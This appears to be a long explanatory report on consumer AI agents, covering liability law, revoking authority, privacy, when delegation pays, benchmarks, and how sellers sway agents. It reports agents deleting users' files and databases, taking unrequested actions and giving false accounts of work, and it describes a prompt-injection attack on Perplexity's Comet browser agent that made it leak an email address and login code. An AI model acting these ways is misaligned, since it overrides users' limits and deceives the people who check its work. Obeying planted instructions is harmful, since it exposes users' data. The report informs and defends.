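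Luitel's remedy is to send the evidence with the order. The provider would keep the user's original words and turn them into a rule that other computers can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase, no handing the job to another agent". The user would approve the rule, and the provider would sign it. A random reference number for the task would accompany every request and appear in each company's records. At the checkout, the retailer would compare the order with the rule and block the order because the rule forbids purchases. The user would get a plain-language receipt saying that the agent had tried to buy and had been stopped.

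AP2 provides some of this. A shop that required AP2 mandates would have rejected the shirt order, because the user never approved a mandate that allowed a purchase. But an agent can use a saved card at an ordinary checkout without a mandate, and not every agent company has built on AP2. LaMontagne notes that OpenAI developed a separate Agentic Commerce Protocol with Stripe. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates, how users can retrieve them, or who bears the loss.

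Public standards are further behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026. Luitel explains that its first phase covers agents inside organisations and postpones agents from untrusted outside sources. A consumer's shopping agent is in the postponed group.

### Who bears the loss

Existing law mostly applies by analogy. Whether the user owes the shop for the shirt is a matter of agency and contract law. Whether her bank must return the money depends on payment law, which has its own tests.

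Agency law covers people who act for others. An employer who sends an assistant to buy a shirt must pay for it, because the assistant had actual authority. She may have to pay even if she told him not to buy it, if her own conduct led the shop to believe he could, for instance by letting him order on her account for years. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and she could then claim the money from the assistant. These rules don't fit software well. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the user placed the order using a tool and has no assistant from whom to claim the money.

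She could try the tool's provider instead. But according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), one task may combine a language model, a harness, plugins and outside services from different companies, so it is hard to show who controlled the decision that went wrong. The paper reports a three-day workshop of 30 experts, so its conclusions are informed judgement rather than a count of cases.

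US contract law has dealt with automated ordering since the 1990s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. In the case of the shirt, the user and the shop would dispute whether the order was attributable to the user. The model law also lets a person cancel some orders she made by mistake on a shop's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to correct the error. That helps someone who typed 11 instead of 1, but it does not clearly help someone whose own program made the mistake.

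American payment law may be harsher. For debit cards and bank transfers, federal rules limit a consumer's loss when another person takes money without her authority and she gets no benefit from it. But the rules exclude payments by someone to whom she gave the card or the login. The official commentary gives the example of a family member who spends more than she allowed. She bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that this person may no longer pay. A bank could argue that the exclusion also covers an agent she connected herself, although the rules refer to a "person" and it is unclear how they apply to a program or the company that runs it. Credit cards protect her somewhat better. The law caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50, and she can separately dispute a charge for goods she refused to accept. But a claim that the use was unauthorised may fail if whoever used the card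 had apparent authority.

PYMNTS describes a possible dispute in which the user calls a charge unauthorised because the agent misread her preferences, while the bank calls it valid. The card networks' private rules decide many of these disputes in practice, but Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, told LaMontagne that the industry is still negotiating whether and how those rules apply to agents.

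In the European Union and the United Kingdom, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A user whose agent buys the wrong shirt can therefore usually return it without proving what she told the agent, though she may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms, restaurant bookings or event tickets for a fixed date, which people also ask agents to book.

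For those she would have to rely on payment law, which also protects her somewhat better than US law does. A payment counts as authorised only if she consented to it, and the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment. A record that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove she consented. The bank has a strong case if she approved the order with a fingerprint, but the outcome is much less certain if the agent paid under a permission from last spring. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't get her a refund for a shirt.

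### The AI AGENT Act

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced S. 5051, a bill that would set federal rules for consumer agents. He was its only sponsor, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as pending there. A bill at that stage has no legal force and often changes.

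In June, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. The draft would give users of online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers the right to appoint "custodial user agents" to shop, manage accounts and post for them. These platforms would have to maintain an interface for the agents, on terms that don't discriminate against outside companies, and offer rival agents the equivalent of what their own agents get. An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

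Platforms could still refuse an agent that is unregistered, that repeatedly helps fraud, or whose user has withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards and charge heavy users a fee in proportion to the cost. A rejected provider could appeal to the FTC. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observes that the privacy and security arrangements such access depends on don't exist yet.

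The agent's duties are strict. Under the June draft, it would have to:

- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit at her expense;
- use her data only for the service she asked for, never for advertising or profiling;
- keep records of its actions as it works and show them to her on request;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission, which she can withdraw.

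No contract or consent form could waive these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The shirt order would plainly break the first duty. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify when an agent can bind its user or who covers the loss. The bill also doesn't cover agents that operate the user's own browser and appear to the site as the user. It is written for agents that connect through a separate interface, whereas Muse, by default, often uses the same one as human visitors.

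### Stopping an agent halfway

Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it because the agent may already have acted. Suppose the user cancels Maya's dinner on Wednesday, after the agent has booked the table and emailed four of the seven friends. Telling the agent to stop should prevent the other three emails, but it won't cancel the table or unsend the first four. The user needs to know what is already done, what is under way and what can still be undone, which a bare "stopped" message leaves out.

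She may want to withdraw the agent's access as well as the task. Muse users can change or revoke the agent's access to particular apps, according to The Paypers. Disconnecting her email stops the agent from reading any more of it, but doesn't by itself remove what the agent has copied into its notes. It also doesn't stop a sub-agent that has the guest list and is still looking for a cake. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing mandates between agents, so it offers no common way to revoke mandates that have been passed on.

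A payment permission is safest when it expires on its own. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An hour is enough to buy a sneaker that is in stock, but a user who wants an agent to watch a price for a month has to leave the mandate open for a month. If she changes her mind in the second week, her cancellation has to reach a company that can refuse the payment. AP2 lets payment companies invalidate tokens they have already issued to stop an agent from spending one mandate twice, and they could do the same to stop an order she no longer wants.

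She should therefore tell the card company or bank as well as the agent. Under the American debit rules, she remains responsible for someone she let into the account until she notifies the bank, and a message typed to a Dot probably doesn't count as notice. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would close part of this gap by requiring a simple way to revoke an agent's authority and a mechanism that promptly notifies the platform. NIST would find or develop standards for doing so in real time.

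### Other people in the inbox

When the user connected her email, she also gave the agent her friends' messages. One friend had mentioned coeliac disease in a message meant for her, and had no say in whether Meta or OpenAI received it. Muse lets the user opt out of AI training but doesn't offer that choice to the people who write to her.

European data protection law exempts people who handle personal data for purely private or household purposes, so the user probably breaks no rule by letting an agent read a friend's email. The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the agent, which needs a lawful basis for processing the friend's data and must meet stricter conditions for health information. The June draft of the American bill defines user data as information about "a specific person" and doesn't require that person to be the agent's user. On that wording, its limits on advertising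 and profiling would protect the friend too, but only the user could ask to see the agent's records.

Those records make the problem worse. To prove that the user asked for a gluten-free menu, the provider may have to keep the email that explains why. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because logs complete enough to settle a dispute can amount to surveillance. They suggest layers of records with different access rights, deletion rules that separate routine data from evidence, and selective disclosure, which reveals only the part of a record that a check needs. AP2 already uses selective disclosure for mandates. If the user allows three shops, the shop that gets the order doesn't have to learn the names of the other two.

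The user can also limit what the agent can read. The agent can find an evening for dinner using a calendar that shows only free and busy times, and the restaurant can prepare a gluten-free meal without knowing which guest will eat it.

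## Which tasks can be handed over safely

Restricting what an agent can read and spend limits the damage it can do, but the user still has to decide whether to give it the task at all. Four tests help with that decision:

1. Can she undo the action? A reversible action is one she can undo at small cost, such as filling a basket or making a refundable booking.
2. How large is the worst loss? Besides money, it could be a missed trip, a damaged relationship or an injury.
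3. Can she check the result cheaply? Checking has to take much less time than doing the task herself.
4. How fully can she state what she wants? The agent has to guess whatever she leaves out.

| Task | Undoing it | Worst loss | Checking it | Stating her wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery reorder | Difficult with fresh food | Usually a few dollars | A glance at the list | Nearly complete, from the last order |
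| Refundable hotel | Free until the deadline | The cancellation charge | Two minutes for dates, address and terms | Partial, since taste matters |
| Non-refundable flight | Rarely possible | The fare, and perhaps the trip | A minute for names, dates and airports | Nearly complete |
| Email to an employer | Impossible once it arrives | Her standing at work, or the job | A minute to read it | Poor, since tone matters |
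| Medical form | Possible until a doctor relies on it | Serious injury | Slow, answer by answer | Complete only if the agent has the facts |

An agent can usually reorder groceries safely, even though the user can't easily undo the order, because a wrong carton of milk costs only a few dollars and last week's order shows almost everything she wants. Substitutions can make the task dangerous. If the shop runs out of oat milk and the agent accepts almond milk for a household with a nut allergy, someone could have an allergic reaction. The user can prevent this by forbidding substitutions.

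The hotel booking can be reversed at no charge only until the cancellation deadline. If the agent books the wrong weekend and she doesn't read the confirmation before then, she will probably be charged for a night. Hotels often sell the same room at a refundable rate and a cheaper non-refundable one, so an agent told to find the lowest price may book the one she can't cancel.

Even a non-refundable flight booking may be reversible for a day. In the United States, an airline must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let the customer cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, provided she books directly and at least a week before departure. A wrong date then costs her nothing if she notices it in time.

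Sending the email is the dangerous step, so the agent can draft it and let her send it. The medical form needs a different division of work because she can't spot a plausible error at a glance, such as a medicine listed as current that she stopped taking in spring. The agent could fill in her address and insurance number and leave the clinical questions blank. It makes more sense to apply the tests to each action than to the whole errand, since most risky errands consist largely of harmless steps.

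### A rule for unsupervised tasks

Suppose an agent saves the user time worth V dollars, gets the task right with probability p, and causes an average loss of L dollars when it gets the task wrong. (In the coat example, p was the chance of a wrong order.) As a simple illustration, unsupervised delegation pays when

V > (1 − p) × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss per task. Suppose delegating a task saves $15 of the user's time and p is 0.95. If a wrong grocery order wastes $10, mistakes cost an average of 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 per order, far less than the user saves. If a wrong flight wastes $600, they cost an average of 0.05 × $600 = $30 per booking, twice what the user saves. Delegating the flight booking breaks even only when p reaches 0.975, or one mistake in forty. If a mistake in an email could cost the user $20,000 in lost earnings, delegation would be worthwhile only if the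 agent made fewer than one such mistake in 1,300 emails.

A fair comparison should allow for the user's own mistakes. If she would book the wrong flight herself 1% of the time, the agent adds four percentage points of risk, which cost $24 on average, still more than $15. Asking her to confirm before payment would change the calculation again, since it lowers the risk but takes a little of her time.

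She also has to know p, which is hard to learn from her own experience when mistakes are expensive. After 20 correct grocery orders in a row, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. She can accept that if each mistake costs $10. But she would have to watch the agent book about 120 flights without an error to show, with the same confidence, that it gets at least 97.5% of them right. Few people will ever buy that many flights, so for expensive tasks she depends on tests that other people have run.

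### How errors compound

The p in the rule refers to the whole task, and it can be much lower than the reliability of a single step. By the same calculation as for the restaurant booking, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step and does not recover from errors completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because agents can recover from some errors and because it assumes that the steps fail independently. In practice, many steps depend on the same reading of the user's request, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If a single misreading were the only possible error and had a 1% chance of happening, the whole task would have a 99% chance of success, however many steps it had. However, the ability to recover from errors does little to help an agent that has misread the request.

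Correlation between errors also matters when a task is repeated. With an independent 5% error rate, a weekly grocery order goes wrong two or three times a year. If the agent instead misreads the usual order of one user in twenty and repeats the mistake every week, the average is the same, but most users never see an error and the rest get 52 a year. Those users can catch the problem by reading their first order or two, whereas independent errors could turn up in any week.

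### OSWorld 2.0

Developers estimate p with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Agents do well on the older ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of OSWorld, whose desktop tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a test on simulated phones, as close to saturation for specialised agents on simple tasks within one app.

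Results on longer work are much worse. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must follow a company's written policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change the claim, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by a language model.

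The scoring program compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. It produces two figures, which *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines precisely. Full completion (binary accuracy) counts a task only if the agent earns the maximum score, while partial credit averages the scores on all 108 tasks. These are some of the results with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Average cost per task |
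|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

The full completion column is the relevant one for a user who wants to hand over a task and forget it. An expense claim with every receipt attached and the wrong total may earn most of the credit, but the employer will still send it back. Partial credit matters more to a user who plans to finish the job herself, although she first has to check which parts the agent got right.

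The rule gives discouraging results with these figures. At $20 an hour, a task of 1.6 hours is worth $32. With p at 0.206, delegation pays only if the average failure costs less than about $40. That includes the $32 of her own time she then spends on the task, which leaves $8 for any actual damage. The agent's running cost of $72 would be extra, though a subscriber doesn't pay it directly. The 83.5% on the older test is not much more encouraging. Two minutes of her time are worth 67 cents, so the average failure there must cost less than about $4.

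Completion also falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison finished a task of more than 163 minutes. This is partly because errors compound. Opus 4.7, limited to one action at a time, averaged 318 steps and completed 13.9% of the tasks. If steps failed independently, even a success rate of about 99.4% per step would lead to a completion rate that low.

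Most failures, however, weren't random slips of that kind. The agents could operate the software, but they lost track of conditions in the request, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. Every model the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The finding about guessing is the least certain, because only six of the 108 tasks required the agent to ask the user something. Tasks that people find easy were often hard for the agents, so a user's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to p.

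An agent can also score well while causing damage. In a separate check for side effects, the researchers describe an agent that successfully published a software project but also published a secret access key that someone had left in a file. A user who checked only whether the project was online would have judged the result correct.

These numbers are limited evidence of how well an agent would buy a coat or book a hotel. Most of the tasks are professional work, with research, education and creative production making up over 40%. The websites are copies that the researchers run, so no site blocks the agent the way Amazon blocked Muse. There are only 108 tasks, so luck could move a result by several points, more than the gap between Opus 4.8's score and the 18.2% that Opus 4.7 reached under similar conditions. The results date from June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer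 models since.

Scores that other developers report on the same tasks may not be comparable. In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the user and graded the few checkpoints that needed judgement. *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen 3.7-Plus for both roles and as the agent, and let the agent type commands as well as click.

### Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol

Benchmarks measure how often agents fail but reveal little about how much damage a rare failure can do. In July 2026, several programmers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had destroyed their data. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, lost almost everything on his Mac. Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a piece of software. Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups. The Indian Express cautioned in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026)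 that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault.

OpenAI then confirmed part of the story. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind its coding agent Codex, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". The deletions most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can access) and without automatic review of its actions. The model needed a temporary folder and tried to redefine `$HOME`, the name programs use to find the user's personal folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

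The users had given GPT-5.6 access to everything, but deleting their files was not part of any task they had set. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and said they shouldn't happen even in the unprotected mode.

Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's case better than it fits Lemos's, because a production database doesn't normally sit in a programmer's personal folder. OpenAI had described a broader problem before these complaints. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that in coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions nobody had requested, although the absolute rates remained low. The Decoder adds that instructions to be especially persistent made the model more likely to do something destructive instead of asking.

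An agent can delete valuable files by mistyping a folder name, or by overeagerly choosing to delete them to get its task done. A rule against deleting files may prevent the deliberate deletion, but it won't stop an agent that has confused two folders. A sandbox protects against both, as long as the valuable files are outside it.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested for destructive behaviour by planting a user's changes in the files and measuring whether the model could finish a task without overwriting them. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwriting, but the two scored equally on a measure that also required finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but for GPT-5.6 it replaced these with training. The test covered overwritten edits and not deleted folders, so a good score offered little reassurance about the deletions.

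OpenAI has since told Codex not to reuse system names such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on deletion commands, and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Anthropic's model mistook a developer's personal folder for a temporary backup. Newer models may have the problem too. In an unverified account, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, Codex user lasertiger blamed a later OpenAI model for more than $10,000 in damage.

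Muse and Dots run in the cloud, so a similar mistake usually wouldn't affect the user's laptop, but an agent with full access to her photo library or inbox could still delete everything in it.

The delegation rule also handles losses of this kind poorly. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 costs $0.50 on average, the same as the occasional wrong groceries. A person who could not replace the $5,000, or the photographs, shouldn't treat the two as equal, because she won't delegate often enough for her losses to average out. Kudish's backups, which he had made before the agent did anything, were better protection than any estimate of p because they turned an irreversible loss into an afternoon's nuisance.

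### "Babysitting AI Agents"

The third test, easy checking, assumes that the user can see when something has gone wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The paper studies "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task, and excludes cases where the agent lacked the ability. Such a failure can occur even when the result is correct. The paper cites Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated its output as successful.

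The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted categories from 120 posts that described failures, used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and arrived at 23 categories in seven groups. A program built on the same language model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a sample that the researchers also labeled themselves, about 95% of the program's labels were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the failures they had found.

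| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, wastes money or stops too early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account, for example of work it never did |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Exceeds its scope, or asks too rarely or too often |
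| Social norms | 6.8% | Flatters, gives in to the user or sounds too certain |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to people who shouldn't have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Meets the stated measure but misses its purpose |

The shares describe what people post about, which is what annoys or alarms them. To find out what users had experienced, the researchers surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read five short scenarios, one per category, and said whether the same thing had ever happened to them. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Only one of 14 had had information exposed. How often participants had experienced each failure had practically no correlation with how often it appeared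 on Reddit.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, they generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting an action that never happened as both serious and hard to notice. If that pattern holds in practice, users who only glance at the result will mostly catch the less serious mistakes. A user who reads "table booked for four" can see at once if the number of people is wrong, but can't tell from the message whether the agent made the booking.

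The ratings are opinions, and most participants were judging a written story rather than an agent at work. They may have rated some failures as more serious because the failures were hidden. The correlation is a reason for caution about relying on checks, but it doesn't measure how many errors go unnoticed.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. This may be because experience shows that most failures are manageable, but the study recruited frequent users, so it would miss anyone an agent had driven away. The severity ratings may also leave out lost time. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, yet called the failure only "slightly serious".

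Changing the instructions was the most common way participants said they would work differently after a failure, making up 36% of the longer-term measures. This seems optimistic, since agents ignored explicit instructions in 13% of the failures on Reddit. Participants tended to propose tighter permissions when agents overstepped their authority, and checking the work themselves when agents gave false reports.

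The study has a clear bias towards programming. Most of its busiest Reddit communities discuss coding tools, and 45% of the survey's participants were software engineers. An agent can give a false report about a hotel booking just as it can about an edited file, but the frequencies could be quite different.

### What people are willing to delegate

Most consumers are more cautious than these frequent users. In December 2026, PYMNTS reported that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy something on its own. The gap roughly fits the first two tests, since a bad purchase costs money and may be hard to reverse, while a bad comparison wastes a few minutes.

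By the delegation rule, 6% looks too low for groceries and about right for flights. An agent that gets 95% of milk orders right is worth using unsupervised if a mistake costs less than $20, even for someone who saves only a dollar's worth of time per order. A general question about purchases doesn't distinguish milk from flights, and people may well answer with expensive purchases in mind. They may also doubt that p is anywhere near 95%, and the benchmark results make that doubt reasonable. What people say they would permit can also differ from what they do permit once an agent has handled a few orders well.

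Programmers already hand over much more to agents. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which the share of interactions that delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. Programmers know the tools better, but they can also find and undo an agent's mistakes unusually easily. Their software usually keeps every earlier version of a file, shows exactly which lines an agent has changed, and can restore the old ones with a single command. The participant who redid the agent's work began by listing its changes and discarding them. A shopper who wants to check or undo an agent's purchase has to rely on an order confirmation and a returns policy.

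## How websites and sellers can mislead an agent

The agent's mistakes described so far have mostly been its own, but a website or seller can also mislead it. Suppose the user asks for a coat under $150 and the agent visits three shops. On the first shop's page, someone has hidden instructions for AI agents to pass on the customer's details, and the agent follows them. At the second shop, it picks a coat described as a best-seller over an identical, cheaper one. The third shop does nothing special, but the agent picks the first coat listed because it comes first.

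The hidden text is a prompt injection, which the agent mistakes for an instruction. The best-seller claim is persuasion, which gives the agent a reason, true or false, to choose a product. The preference for the first coat is a choice bias: the agent favours an option for a reason the user doesn't share.

Ideally, developers would block every prompt injection, because no user wants an agent that follows a seller's instructions. They can't block persuasion in the same way, because the agent needs sellers' descriptions to choose a product. A bias in how the agent chooses can also cost the user money, even when every seller is honest.

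### Why an agent is more exposed than a chatbot

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. The software that runs the agent can label each part, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a page's. But the model learns this priority only from examples, so an unfamiliar page can override it. Programmers largely solved a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a standard language model has no separate channel for commands.

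Persuasion works on an agent because it can't touch a coat and has to rely on what others write about it. It also learned from text by people who often treat popularity and expert approval as signs of quality. The causes of choice biases are less clear, although researchers have long known that the order of options in a prompt affects a model's answer. If two coats look equally good, their position often determines which one the agent picks.

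A chatbot can be misled in all these ways too, but the user normally reads its answer before anything happens. An agent may read the same hostile page while it is signed in to the user's email and able to send messages. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, but a useful personal agent needs them all. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that users become more exposed as they grant agents more permissions.

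In August 2025, the browser company Brave showed that text on a web page could misdirect the agent built into Comet, a consumer browser from its competitor Perplexity. Brave's researchers planted instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the account's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the inbox and posted both in a public reply. Brave used a test account, so this doesn't show that criminals have robbed anyone this way. But the researchers had asked only for a summary, so users who ask an agent only to read a page are still at risk if it can do more than read.

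### How often injections succeed

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested injections in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Each customer has an agent that searches for businesses, messages the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays. The businesses are fictional Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music.

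The researchers score a purchase as its value to the customer minus its price, and set the value of a suitable item at twice the average price of the items. If dinners cost $20 on average, a suitable one is worth $40 to the customer, and buying it for $20 scores $20. If she asked for live music and the dinner has none, it is worth nothing to her, and buying it for $20 scores −$20. This score resembles usefulness as defined earlier, except that it leaves out her time.

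To test manipulation, the researchers changed the descriptions that businesses show to agents, adding fake awards, invented customer numbers, frightening claims about competitors or injected instructions. These changes had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulating business when its description contained injected instructions.

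Newer models have since replaced these and may well resist the same texts. But the attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works on the latest model.

Companies have run similar tests on agents they were about to release. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that injections succeeded in 62% of 31 test scenarios without safeguards and in 23% with the released model, not counting a separate monitor that could pause the agent. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports success rates of 23.6% without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. Each company chose its own attacks, so the figures don't show which agent was safer. Neither company's tests covered Muse or Dots.

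Such a rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent has met it. The user's risk also depends on how often the agent meets attacks, which is much harder to measure. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a year for a user and an attack succeeds 11.2% of the time. If one of those pages is hostile, the chance of a successful attack that year is about 11%. If ten are hostile and the attacks are independent, it is about 70% (1 − 0.888¹⁰). A rate that seems tolerable in a test may therefore be far too high for an agent that reads thousands of pages.

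### The price of a best-seller claim

An ordinary sales pitch may be enough to sway an agent, without any need to hijack it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such pitches in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications, added one sentence to one description, and asked which it would recommend. They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's value to the seller.

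The experiment covered headphones and coffee machines, with six pairs of each, and ran to 113,472 trials. Each product carried the claim equally often and appeared first equally often. These are some of the results for headphones:

| Sentence added to the description | Premium with GPT-4o | Premium with Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
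| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% |

If the same premium applied to coats, GPT-4o would choose a $146 best-seller over an identical $130 coat about half the time. Because both coats cost less than $150, the agent would stay within its scope and the shop would receive a valid mandate. The user would pay $16 extra without any sign that something had gone wrong.

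Some of this influence may be reasonable. If 10,000 people have bought a product, that is evidence about it, and the model did give more weight to relevant praise. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. The effect of the last sentence in the table is harder to defend. The competing product's description gave the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", so the 22.3% premium came only from the wording.

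The gap between the two models is partly due to how they respond to price. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet also favored the product with the expert recommendation, but it stopped choosing that product after a small price increase. GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive of two identical products 35% of the time when it cost 10% more and neither carried a claim. A model that accepts a large premium may therefore be easily swayed by claims or give little weight to price, and the user loses the same amount either way.

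GPT-4o, the main model in the experiment, is old, and choosing between two products is much simpler than real shopping. The percentages also shifted by several points when the researchers reworded the question, so the ranking of the claims is more reliable than any single figure.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested how agents that search the web and write reports handle false claims. On average, the agents adopted a false conclusion in about 65% of cases, and it made almost no difference whether the misleading pages came first or last in the search results. When the agents read the misleading material shortly before writing their conclusions, the rate was between 77% and 94%. The tests did not include shopping agents, but an agent that compares coats by reading review sites does much the same work.

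Sellers can use AI to reword product descriptions so that agents choose their products more often. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a mock online shop where an agent chooses among eight products. The researchers recorded 200 choices in each category, had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and then repeated the test. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one increased an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points.

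Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, so the gains might shrink if competitors did the same, as they probably would. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) expect sellers to tailor their data to agents much as websites tailored their pages to search engines. *Toolflation* (2026) gives an early example from 20 simulated markets for software tools, run in September 2026 with AI agents as sellers. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote their descriptions on 77% of their turns, and those using Grok 4.6 did so on all or nearly all of theirs. The markets' rules blocked 1,635 submissions from Claude Opus 5 for their length, more than two per turn. These figures measure how often agents rewrote descriptions, not whether they lied, but a buyer's agent would have to choose from descriptions that other agents had repeatedly revised to attract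 it.

### First in the list and first to reply

In their mock shop, Allouah and colleagues also randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure each effect separately. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second or third place in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 choose it five times as often. Moving it from the second row to the first had about the same effect as halving its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but far less effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Therefore, no single position is best for every agent.

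Labels also affected the agents' choices. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The agents discounted advertising but relied heavily on the shop's own recommendation. This reliance serves the user only if the shop chooses its picks with her interests in mind.

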